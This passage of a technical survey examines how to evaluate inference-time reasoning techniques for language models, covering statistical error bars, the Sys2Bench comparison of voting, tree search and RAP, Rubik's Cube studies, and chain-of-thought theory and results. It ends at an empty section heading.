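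An average over task families is hard to interpret. In Yao and colleagues' results, a single chain averages 57% over GSM8K, StrategyQA and Game of 24, and tree search averages 82%. Nearly all of that 25-point lead comes from Game of 24, and without it the lead is 2.5 points. The weights are also arbitrary, because a family with more datasets counts for more in a benchmark such as Parashar and colleagues', which has eleven datasets in five families. It is better to report each task separately.

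### Error bars for a difference

The questions in a test are a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. The standard error estimates how far a measured accuracy typically lies from the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

or 3.7 points for 150 questions and an accuracy of 70%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

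To compare two techniques, one could combine their separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). But if both answered the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference in score on each question. Suppose technique A answers 108 of 150 questions correctly and technique B answers 105. They disagree on 15 questions, with A alone right on nine and B alone right on six. The difference on each question, d, is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error of its average is

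SE = √(Var(d)/n) = 2.6 points.

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Pairing the results by question halves this to 2.6, because differences in difficulty that affect both techniques cancel out. Even so, the 95% interval for A's lead of 2 points runs from −3.1 to +7.1, so these results don't show which technique is better.

In 28 of Mirzaei's comparisons, each on 150 paired questions, the standard error ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with a median of 2.6. A test of this size can usually detect a difference of five or six points, but not one of two or three. With the 100 questions per dataset that Wang and colleagues used, the standard errors would be about 1.6 to 3.9 points.

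Mirzaei calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. The program draws 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference between the techniques on that set. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for more complicated quantities, such as the accuracy of voting at another technique's cost, estimated by interpolation.

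Both methods assume that the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups, such as translations of the same problem, the true error is larger than calculated. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Repeated answers to the same question also form a group, so twenty attempts at each of 30 problems provide 600 answers but only 30 independent questions.

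Testing many techniques also makes false positives more likely. If 36 independent comparisons involve no real differences, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The Holm correction reduces this risk by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, 15 had intervals that excluded zero. Ten, all in favour of voting, remained significant after a correction within each combination of model and dataset, but only two did after a correction across all 36.

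### Variation between runs

Running the same model on the same questions again usually gives a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

Var = (V_q + V_a/K)/n,

where V_q is the variance in difficulty between questions and V_a is the average variance between answers to the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions, which makes V_q 1/12 and V_a 1/6. Four runs then halve the variance, but even an unlimited number would remove only two thirds of it.

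Pairing and repeated runs work well together because pairing reduces the statistical error that remains after repetition. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if each model answers each problem once and the comparison is unpaired. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

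Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs. Doing so changes the system being tested, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce. It also doesn't guarantee identical results, because hardware differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, scores on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

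Statistical error is largest on small tests. The AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems, so one problem is worth 6.7 points on a single paper and 3.3 on both combined. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found that accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), most comparisons on the 2025 AIME use only one run, and even two sets of five runs can give different results.

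A small test can still detect a very large effect. On the 2025 AIME, Sharma and Chopra's sequential procedure solved 23 of the 30 problems and voting solved 9. That gap is about four standard errors even if we ignore that both methods attempted the same problems, though it was the largest gap in their 45 comparisons.

Published intervals often leave out some of this variation. Mirzaei's bootstrap resamples questions but not runs, so the intervals for voting, best-of-N and debate are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models to be 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

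Rankings are unstable for the same reason. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on four sets of 30 competition problems, running each model 80 times per problem. It compared rankings based on one run with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80, using Kendall's τ to measure agreement. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Even the best ranking methods reached only about 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the problem set. For 20 models, a τ of 0.8 means that the two rankings order 19 of the 190 pairs differently.

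The number of runs needed for a stable ranking also depends on the measure. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked eleven models in a similar way. Rankings by average accuracy took about 27 runs to stabilize on one competition and 44 on another, while rankings by coverage took about 49 and 70. On the AIME, rankings by coverage often failed to stabilize within 80 runs. These studies ranked models, but techniques that differ by only a few points should be at least as hard to rank.

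*Don't Pass@k* proposes not declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. This rule is easy to apply, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant, especially in a paired comparison. An interval for the paired difference is more informative. The paper's intervals also cover only variation between runs on a fixed set of questions, so they may be too narrow for conclusions about new questions.

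### Shared samples or whole systems

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison. In a shared-bank comparison, the model generates one set of samples, and every selection rule chooses from that set. In an end-to-end comparison, each technique has its own generated text, judgements and stopping point.

Comparing selection rules on the same samples removes chance differences in generation. With one of the models they tested, single responses to the 120 competition problems were right 75.56% of the time. Choosing from 80 responses by the average log probability of their tokens, a measure of the model's confidence, lowered accuracy to 65.83%, while voting raised it to 78.33%. Both rules chose from the same responses, so the gap must come from the selection rule. At least one of the 80 responses was right for 91.67% of the problems. Mirzaei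 used the same design to compare a model's choice among eight samples with a simple count.

But this design can't show whether a technique saves tokens by stopping early, because the samples already exist. It also can't test debate, Self-Refine or tree search as a whole, because these techniques change what the model writes. They need an end-to-end comparison, which measures the results a user would get but doesn't show which component produced them. If tree search beats voting, for example, the cause could be its prompts, its evaluator or the search itself. To find out, researchers have to change one component at a time. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the evaluator in Tree of Thoughts with random choices, and accuracy on Game of 24 fell steeply.

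### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Which resource did the researchers match, and did they count the cost of judging answers as well as generating them?
2. Could the technique run in the same way on a new problem that has no answer key?
3. Did every technique have equally informative prompts, the same checkers and similar tuning on separate questions?
4. Does a correct result mean a final answer, a valid proof or a valid plan, and how many responses could the grader not read?
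5. How far are the scores from chance and from 100%, and does one task account for most of the average?
6. How many questions and runs are there, and is there an interval for the paired difference?
7. How many techniques and configurations did the researchers try, and did they correct for that number?
8. Does the experiment test a selection rule on shared samples or a whole system?

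## Sys2Bench: four techniques on eleven tasks

Mirzaei tested only on mathematics, and Wang and colleagues mostly on mathematics, so their results are of little use for judging performance on planning or logic. Parashar and colleagues built the Sys2Bench benchmark to test the same models on all five task families. From the results, they concluded that no single technique consistently does best. The scores here come from their February 2025 preprint. The study was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

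### Tasks, models and settings

Five of the eleven datasets are GSM8K, ProntoQA, StrategyQA, Game of 24 and Blocksworld. AQuA adds multiple-choice algebra problems. In the Sys2Bench version of HotPotQA, each question comes with supporting facts and calls for a one- or two-word answer.

In bin packing, a new task, the model has to fit items of given weights into as few bins as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10 and the weights are 4, 5, 5 and 6. Filling one bin after another in the order given takes three bins, but putting 4 with 6 and 5 with 5 takes only two. A poor early choice can therefore lead to a wrong answer, as in Game of 24.

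The other three tasks involve planning. In Trip Plan, the model must plan a tour that spends a set number of days in each city and uses only available flights. In Calendar Plan, it must find a meeting time when everyone is free. In Rubik's Cube, it must find a sequence of turns that solves a scrambled 2×2 cube.

On ProntoQA, an answer counts as correct only if the chain of deductions is right, and on the planning tasks the whole plan has to be right. On the other tasks, only the final answer has to be right.

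Parashar and colleagues tested five ordinary models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They ran chain-of-thought with up to five worked examples in the prompt. For self-consistency, they took a vote over five such chains. The default temperature was 0.8.

In Sys2Bench, Tree of Thoughts used beam search, keeping the five best-rated partial solutions after each step on most tasks and ten on the planning tasks, which have more possible actions. The maximum depth ranged from 4 steps on Game of 24 to 20 on Trip Plan. Each model rated partial solutions from 1 to 10, except for Llama 8B, whose ratings came from its token scores. Llama 8B therefore differs from the larger models in how it rated partial solutions as well as in size.

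RAP also needs token scores, and Parashar and colleagues ran it only on Llama 8B. They allowed up to ten rollouts per problem. Each rollout follows one path through the tree and updates the estimated value of the steps along it. RAP requires every task to be rewritten as a planning problem, so they tested it on eight of the eleven datasets.

Two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, answered with no added technique. Their prompts gave the required format but no worked examples, as OpenAI advised.

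### Results by family

The table compares voting and Tree of Thoughts on Llama 405B, the largest open model in the study, and adds o1 for reference. All scores are percentages.

| Family | Task | Llama 405B, voting | Llama 405B, Tree of Thoughts | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Arithmetic | AQuA | 86.2 | 85.8 | 91.0 |
| Logical | ProntoQA | 89.0 | About 62 | 74.0 |
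| Commonsense | HotPotQA | 41.0 (single chain) | 31.5 | 59.0 |
| Commonsense | StrategyQA | 78.5 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Algorithmic | Game of 24 | 6.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Algorithmic | Bin packing | 64.0 | 81.0 | 99.0 |
| Planning | Blocksworld | 52.1 | 19.9 | 99.2 |
| Planning | Trip Plan | 34.3 | 29.5 | 58.3 |
| Planning | Calendar Plan | 45.6 | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| Planning | Rubik's Cube | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

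Parashar and colleagues conclude that tree search is a poor fit for arithmetic because models can't reliably judge their own intermediate steps and so keep wrong ones. Tree search is clearly a poor fit for the smallest model. On GSM8K, Tree of Thoughts scored 26.7 points below voting with Llama 8B, but only 5.0 below with Llama 70B and 1.5 below with Llama 405B. The gap narrows partly because scores approach 100%. On AQuA, where scores were further from that limit, GPT-4o did 5.9 points worse with tree search than with voting, and GPT-4o mini did 1.2 points better. For the larger models, then, the case against tree search in arithmetic is mainly that it uses more compute without improving accuracy.

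The loss on ProntoQA is much larger. GPT-4o scored 91.8% with a single chain and 32.8% with Tree of Thoughts. Voting didn't help either, scoring 91.4%. This is unsurprising because the score depends on the proof, while voting considers only the final answers.

o1 scored 74.0% on the same task and o1-mini 64.0%, both well below GPT-4o's single chain. It would be odd if a model trained to reason at length were worse at following rules about butterflies and insects, and the prompts offer another explanation. GPT-4o had worked examples of the kind of proof that the marking program accepts, while o1 had only a description of the format. It may have lost marks for skipping or rephrasing steps. Giving both models the same examples, or marking only the true-or-false verdicts, would help to settle this.

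For the commonsense and algorithmic tasks, the effect of tree search also depends on the model. The next table gives the difference in accuracy between Tree of Thoughts and a single chain, in percentage points.

| Task | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | −0.6 | −9.5 | −7.2 | −14.7 |
| StrategyQA | +20.5 | +3.5 | −9.1 | −5.7 |
| Game of 24 | +51.0 | +62.0 | +29.0 | +48.0 |
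| Bin packing | +24.0 | +36.0 | +22.0 | +2.0 |

On both commonsense tasks, tree search makes the model write out supporting facts before it answers. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the Llama models could use these facts on StrategyQA because the answer is only yes or no, whereas on HotPotQA they led to more invented answers. But the GPT models answered the same yes-or-no questions, and tree search made them less accurate. Llama 70B's 20.5-point gain on StrategyQA may be due more to its weak starting point. Its single chains were right 61.5% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time, and tree search raised this to 82.0%, roughly level with o1.

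Tree search succeeds most clearly on Game of 24, as it did for Yao and colleagues, and its success again depends on a capable model. Llama 8B solved 6% of the puzzles with a single chain and 1% with Tree of Thoughts, while Llama 70B solved 8% and 59%. Wang and colleagues found the same reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Sys2Bench, the evaluator also changed between the 8B and 70B models, which could explain part of the reversal.

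On bin packing, two strong models did better with different techniques. Llama 405B scored 81.0% with tree search and 64.0% with voting, while GPT-4o scored 77.0% with tree search and 86.0% with voting. GPT-4o's single chains were already right 75% of the time, compared with 45% for Llama's, so search had less room to improve on them.

On the planning tasks, larger models scored higher with voting, but not consistently with Tree of Thoughts. On Blocksworld, the three Llama models, from smallest to largest, scored 4.5%, 30.7% and 52.1% with voting and 13.9%, 4.6% and 19.9% with Tree of Thoughts. GPT-4o mini also beat GPT-4o, by 23.1% to 12.4%, when both used Tree of Thoughts. Parashar and colleagues write that Tree of Thoughts helps smaller models on Blocksworld and Trip Plan. On Trip Plan, GPT-4o mini did score higher with Tree of Thoughts than with voting (7.8% against 5.0%), but Llama 8B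 scored lower (2.0% against 12.0%).

They also divided the Blocksworld and Trip Plan problems by length and ran Llama 405B on each group. Tree search did well on short problems, but its benefit faded beyond about four steps or cities, and on longer problems it scored lower than a single chain.

o1 solved 99.2% of the Blocksworld problems in a single response, against 48.3% for o1-mini. On Calendar Plan it scored 90.0%, while GPT-4o's best result with any of the three techniques was 47.4%. Training a model to reason made far more difference on these two tasks than any technique applied to GPT-4o. Commonsense was another matter, with o1 only 1.2 points ahead of GPT-4o's vote on StrategyQA.

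### Tokens on the smallest model

Parashar and colleagues also counted generated tokens for all four techniques on Llama 8B, on three of the tasks.

| Technique | Blocksworld | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 3.5%, 32,000 tokens | 6.0%, 8,000 tokens | 79.8%, 19,000 tokens |
| Vote over five chains | 4.5%, 170,000 tokens | 6.0%, 40,000 tokens | 86.7%, 240,000 tokens |
| Tree of Thoughts | 13.9%, 1.1 million tokens | 1.0%, 36 million tokens | 60.0%, 4.4 million tokens |
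| RAP | 46.8%, 490,000 tokens | 1.0%, 15 million tokens | 87.3%, 9.9 million tokens |

The token counts are probably totals for a set of problems. If the 8,000 tokens for single chains on Game of 24 cover 100 puzzles, each chain averages 80 tokens, which is about right for three short equations.

On GSM8K, RAP scored 0.6 points higher than voting and used about 41 times as many tokens. Even if both techniques had answered all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so there is no good evidence that RAP was more accurate.

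The ratio of 41 is less certain than it looks. Five chains should use about five times as many tokens as one, and they do on Blocksworld and Game of 24, but on GSM8K they used almost thirteen times as many. The chains in the vote may have been longer, or the two totals may cover different numbers of questions. If voting actually used five times as many tokens as the single chain in the table, RAP used over 100 times as many as voting.

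The results on Blocksworld were the opposite. RAP solved more than ten times as many problems as voting while using 2.9 times as many tokens, and it was more accurate than Tree of Thoughts and used fewer tokens.

A larger vote would almost certainly not have closed that gap. RAP's tokens would pay for about 15 single chains. Suppose each chain had a 3.5% chance of success on every problem. Then at least one of the 15 would be right on

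1 − (1 − 0.035)¹⁵ = 41%

of the problems. That figure is generous. If some problems are harder than others, as they surely are, coverage is lower for the same average accuracy, because extra attempts are wasted on the easiest and hardest problems. And coverage assumes a perfect judge, while a vote would often pick one of the many wrong plans. So even best-of-N with a plan checker would probably have done worse than RAP's 46.8% for the same number of tokens.

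RAP brought Llama 8B close to the 52.1% that voting achieved with a model fifty times its size, and above GPT-4o's 41.5% with voting. One likely reason is that RAP has the model predict the arrangement of the blocks after every action, so the current arrangement is in its context when it chooses the next one. But RAP's prompts also needed a lot of design work for each task, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the search.

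On Game of 24, both kinds of tree search did worse than a single chain while using at least 1,800 times as many tokens. A search can't work if the model's ratings don't distinguish promising positions from hopeless ones. With GPT-4o, whose ratings were evidently better, Tree of Thoughts solved 62% of the puzzles for about $60 per hundred.

### How far the results can be trusted

Parashar and colleagues didn't give the techniques equal compute. Voting always used five chains, while tree search used whatever its settings required. Where voting won, equal compute would probably only have widened its lead, assuming that tree search also used more compute with the larger models. Tree search's wins are harder to interpret, because the extra compute could explain them.

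More votes are unlikely to change the result on Game of 24. Llama 405B solved 7% of the puzzles with one chain and 6% with five, and Yao and colleagues got only 9% by voting over a hundred GPT-4 chains. The bin packing result is much less certain. Going from one chain to five raised Llama 405B from 45% to 64%, and nothing suggests that the improvement stops at five. With as many tokens as tree search used, voting might well have reached 81%.

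Some of the test sets are also small enough for chance to matter. Game of 24 and bin packing seem to have 100 problems each, since the cost figure for Game of 24 refers to 100 puzzles and every score on both tasks is a whole percentage. If so, Llama 405B's 17-point gain on bin packing is 2.7 standard errors even without pairing, so it is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o's 9-point loss is only 1.7 standard errors and could be luck. The contrast between the models is firmer than either result alone, because the 26-point swing is about three standard errors. It is therefore fairly safe to say that tree search, compared with a vote over five chains, helped Llama more than GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o did worse with tree search than with voting.

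Several of the smaller differences are too small to be meaningful. The Llama scores on StrategyQA come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 questions. Tree of Thoughts' one-point lead with Llama 405B would then amount to two questions. The 0.6% scores on Rubik's Cube probably represent one solved cube out of 150 to 180. But the 32-point gap between voting and tree search on Blocksworld would be convincing even with 100 problems or fewer.

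Sys2Bench tested RAP on only one model, the weakest, so RAP's failure on Game of 24 may be due to the model rather than the technique. Tree of Thoughts scored only 1% with that model but solved most of the puzzles with larger ones. Sys2Bench also doesn't show whether RAP would keep its lead on Blocksworld with a model that can already solve half the problems by voting.

Both kinds of tree search also had the answering model judge partial solutions. On Blocksworld, Game of 24 and Rubik's Cube, a program could have tracked the current position exactly and rejected illegal moves. Parashar and colleagues observe that the strong results others have reported for extra inference-time computation depend on verifiers or outside models. The low planning scores for Tree of Thoughts therefore apply to search guided by the model's own ratings, and search with a simulator could give a very different result.

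Finally, Sys2Bench leaves out best-of-N, Self-Refine and debate. An earlier study, *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), compared debate with Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search on planning tasks written in ordinary language, including travel scheduling. Debate did about as well as Monte Carlo tree search on both tasks, although it has no explicit search procedure. The paper suggests that considering several solutions may matter more than how the model produces them. The comparison doesn't show whether debate would beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

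### The explanation by bias

Parashar and colleagues suggest that most of the failures come from what they call LLM bias. A language model tends to produce certain lines of reasoning and leave out others, and further computation mostly produces more of the same. In a search with many steps, they argue, the bias at each step adds to the errors from earlier steps, so results get worse as problems get longer.

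This is plausible and would explain why tree search does worst on long problems, but no experiment in the study isolates it. Tree search can fail because the model never proposes the right step, or because it proposes the right step and then rates it too low. Only the first failure involves favouring certain lines of reasoning. The paper gives both explanations, attributing failures in arithmetic to the model selecting wrong steps and failures in planning to the model not generating accurate actions.

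An experiment on Game of 24 or Blocksworld could distinguish the two, because a program can work out which partial solutions in these tasks still lead to the goal. The experiment would record at each step whether the candidates included such a solution and whether the search kept it. A better evaluator would help if good candidates were usually present but discarded, while more varied proposals would help if they were never present.

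RAP's result on Blocksworld is some evidence against a general bias in what the model proposes. The same Llama 8B solved 13.9% of the problems with Tree of Thoughts and 46.8% with RAP, so it must have been able to produce the right actions for at least 46.8% of them. Something else limited its performance with Tree of Thoughts, whether the ratings, the prompts or the lack of an up-to-date description of the blocks.

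The strongest evidence that the models were repeating familiar patterns comes from Rubik's Cube. Parashar and colleagues compared the models' moves with popular solving sequences published online. About 75% of GPT-4o's moves and 90% of o1-mini's matched such sequences, compared with about 20% for o1. The researchers take this as a sign that the models retrieve solutions instead of reasoning. Using known sequences isn't a mistake in itself, since people who solve cubes quickly also use them, but it's hard to choose one that fits the cube at hand. Relying less on them didn't help o1, which, like the other models, solved at most a cube or so.

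### Rubik's Cube after Sys2Bench

Because every system failed on the cube, Parashar and colleagues concluded that language models at the time could not do the task. Later studies are more detailed, largely because they vary how scrambled the cube is. A cube that is one turn from solved takes one move to solve, while a fully scrambled one requires a long plan.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, tested models on 2×2 cubes scrambled by one, two or three turns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31%, 28% and 16% of them respectively, and OpenAI's small reasoning model GPT-5-nano solved none. These scores are surprisingly low for puzzles with such short solutions, and the test conditions may be partly responsible. The sample prompt for the study's small Sudoku task limits each response to 150 words. If the cube prompt had a similar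 limit, the reasoning models had little chance to reason. It is also suspicious that GPT-5-nano solved none of the one-turn cubes when Qwen2.5-3B, a much weaker model, solved 14%.

The same study raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on cubes scrambled with three turns from 4% to 90% by training it. Very small neural networks, with about 10,000 parameters each, first learned to solve cubes by trial and error. The language model then learned from their solutions and practised on cubes itself. Its accuracy fell to 58% on four-turn scrambles and 45% on five-turn scrambles, which were longer than any it had trained on. The result shows that a small language model can output correct solutions to short scrambles, though the method is not an inference-time technique because it changes the model's weights.

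*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. One was the Rubik's Cube, usually the standard 3×3 version. Its difficulty depended on the length of the scramble, and a program simulated every turn of the proposed solution.

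Across the nine puzzles, Utsho and colleagues found that accuracy tended to collapse beyond a certain level instead of declining gradually, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. They read the collapse as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, but a small, constant error rate can also make accuracy drop steeply on a puzzle whose solution length grows quickly from level to level, because errors compound over a long solution.

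In *Cube Bench*, Anand and Shareghi (2025) showed pictures of the cube to seven models that accept images as well as text. Accuracy still fell sharply with longer scrambles, and models that went wrong partway through a solution rarely recovered. Some could reconstruct the faces of the cube accurately but chose bad moves.

Having the model write a program to solve cubes avoids most of these problems. In the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, each model had one attempt to write such a program in Python, without using a ready-made cube-solving package. The testers then ran each program on 300 scrambled cubes. Sakana's two Fugu models and one of three competing models wrote programs that solved all 300, while the other two competitors' programs crashed before solving any. The faster Fugu program's solutions averaged about 21 turns, which suggests the cubes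 were 3×3, because a 2×2 cube never needs more than 11.

Once the program exists, solving another cube takes no tokens. The faster Fugu program needed 1.9 seconds of ordinary computing per cube. Tree of Thoughts uses tokens to search on every problem and relies on the model to keep track of every position. The 2×2 cube has only 3,674,160 positions, few enough for a simple program to search them all. Every technique in Sys2Bench failed to solve cubes by writing out moves, but that doesn't show whether a model could write a program to solve them.

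### What carries over to current models

Every system in the original study failed on the cube, but o1 scored 98% or more on GSM8K, bin packing and Blocksworld. With a model at least that strong, those three tasks can distinguish good techniques from bad ones only by cost. The 32-point difference between voting and tree search on Blocksworld applies to Llama 405B, and someone using a reasoning model that solves nearly every problem in one response has no reason to choose either.

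Parashar and colleagues also never applied a technique to a reasoning model. They compared a single answer from o1 with other models using voting or search, so Sys2Bench can't show whether five answers from o1 would be better than one, or whether search would help a model that already tries several approaches in its chain of thought. o1 scored 58.3% on Trip Plan, which left plenty of room for improvement.

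*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is more recent and covers different tasks. It tested six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five difficult benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine, and also drew on two cybersecurity evaluations. Different tasks responded to different ways of using computation, which suggests that the best use still depends on the problem. A score at one fixed budget also did not fully show what a model could do with more computation, and the paper warns that this gap may grow as models improve.

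## A single chain of reasoning, prompted or trained

A single chain of thought used the least compute of the techniques in Sys2Bench, and the others build on it. Computer scientists can explain fairly precisely how the steps help the model, and their explanation predicts which tasks should benefit from a chain.

### What written steps make possible

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before producing its next token, however long the question is.

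Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists sixty swaps of two cups each. If the model has to name the right cup immediately, it must work through all sixty swaps within its layers. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, because the text already records the earlier results. This also fits the finding that printing a row of dots didn't help, since dots don't record where the ball is.

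Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the written steps add. Let n be the length of the question, t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before answering, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE(s) contains those it can solve with about s cells of memory. To prove the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that carries out one step of the machine per token and retrieves what the machine last stored from its earlier output. The right side means that a transformer with a short chain can't do much more than a machine with a small memory. They also show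 that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit circuits of a fixed depth, which excludes the cups if the list of swaps can be any length |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no reasoning problem that benefits |
| About n | Any task that consists of updating one of a fixed number of states, including the cups |
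| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The exclusions rest on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues that a chain of reasoning lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

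The theorems establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern questions of unlimited length. A deep network could in principle handle sixty swaps without a chain by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, finishing in about six rounds. A chain becomes necessary only when the dependent steps need more layers than the network has, and it helps only if the model gets the individual steps right.

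### Which families should gain

A single chain of reasoning should clearly help with logical deduction. The rules in a ProntoQA problem form a network of one-way links, from butterflies to lepidopterans to insects to six-legged things, so deciding whether Stella is six-legged means checking whether a path leads from Stella to that category. Arithmetic word problems should gain too, because most of the calculations use the result of an earlier one. In planning, an action's effect depends on where the previous actions left the blocks, so a chain that records the arrangement should help.

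How well a single chain works on an algorithmic task depends on whether the model knows a procedure for it. If it does, the chain can carry out that procedure step by step. If the task requires search, as Game of 24 does, the chain has to be long enough to include the failed attempts. GPT-4's chains of three equations were too short to include any, and they did slightly worse than immediate answers.

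Commonsense questions should gain least, because they take few steps and no amount of calculation will supply a missing fact.

The textbook difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to how many tokens a model needs to solve it. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, gave five reasoning models twelve algorithmic tasks with lists of 10 to 100 numbers, and compared average response length with each task's worst-case running time. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.21. With lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to sort correctly half the time than to solve subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. Subset sum is harder for a computer in the worst case, but a random instance often has a solution that the model can find with a few good guesses, whereas sorting requires writing out the whole list, with a chance of error at every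 entry.

### Prompted chains in 2024

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of these predictions on ordinary models, though it is now a historical one. It searched the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9% across those three categories together, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across all other categories.

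They then ran their own comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets, asking each model either to reason step by step or to answer immediately. The table shows accuracy for one small model and one large one, first with immediate answers and then with step-by-step reasoning.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 18.5 → 85.4 | 58.8 → 95.8 |
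| MATH | Competition mathematics | 13.8 → 47.2 | 35.2 → 73.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mostly algorithmic and logical puzzles | 45.6 → 62.8 | 64.5 → 84.6 |
| FOLIO | First-order logic in plain English | 56.7 → 58.6 | 62.6 → 79.8 |
| MuSR object placements | Stories in which people move things around | 53.5 → 55.5 | 45.3 → 67.6 |
| StrategyQA | Multi-step commonsense | 68.6 → 73.7 | 85.5 → 84.5 |
| PiQA | Physical commonsense | 84.2 → 85.0 | 95.5 → 95.9 |

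The pattern is close to the predicted one, and it suggests that the number of dependent steps in a task matters more than how the task is classified. Sprague and colleagues classify the MuSR stories as "soft reasoning", together with reading comprehension, but following these stories requires tracking where each object is and who saw it move. GPT-4o gained 22 points on MuSR, more than it did on formal logic. Llama 8B gained 2 points on both, presumably because it made too many mistakes in individual steps.

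The commonsense results fit the headline finding less neatly. Accuracy on StrategyQA improved significantly for 10 of the 14 models, even after a strict correction for the number of tests, though not for GPT-4o. The dataset's questions were designed to require several steps, so some gain is expected. Direct answering also used less computation in this comparison, so a gain of a point or two is small for a few hundred extra tokens.

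MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, allows a finer comparison because it mixes subjects. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought. The split is crude because it depends partly on what the model wrote, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

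A further experiment separated the effect of making a plan from the effect of carrying it out. The model first translated each mathematics problem into a Python program and each logic problem into formal statements. It then answered immediately, worked through this plan step by step, or passed it to a program that could execute it. Working through the steps accounted for most of the gain over direct answering, as one would expect if a chain helps mainly by carrying intermediate results. But an external program executed the plan better than the model in most settings, so ordinary software is often more useful than a chain on the tasks where chains help most.

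### Tasks where writing steps lowers accuracy

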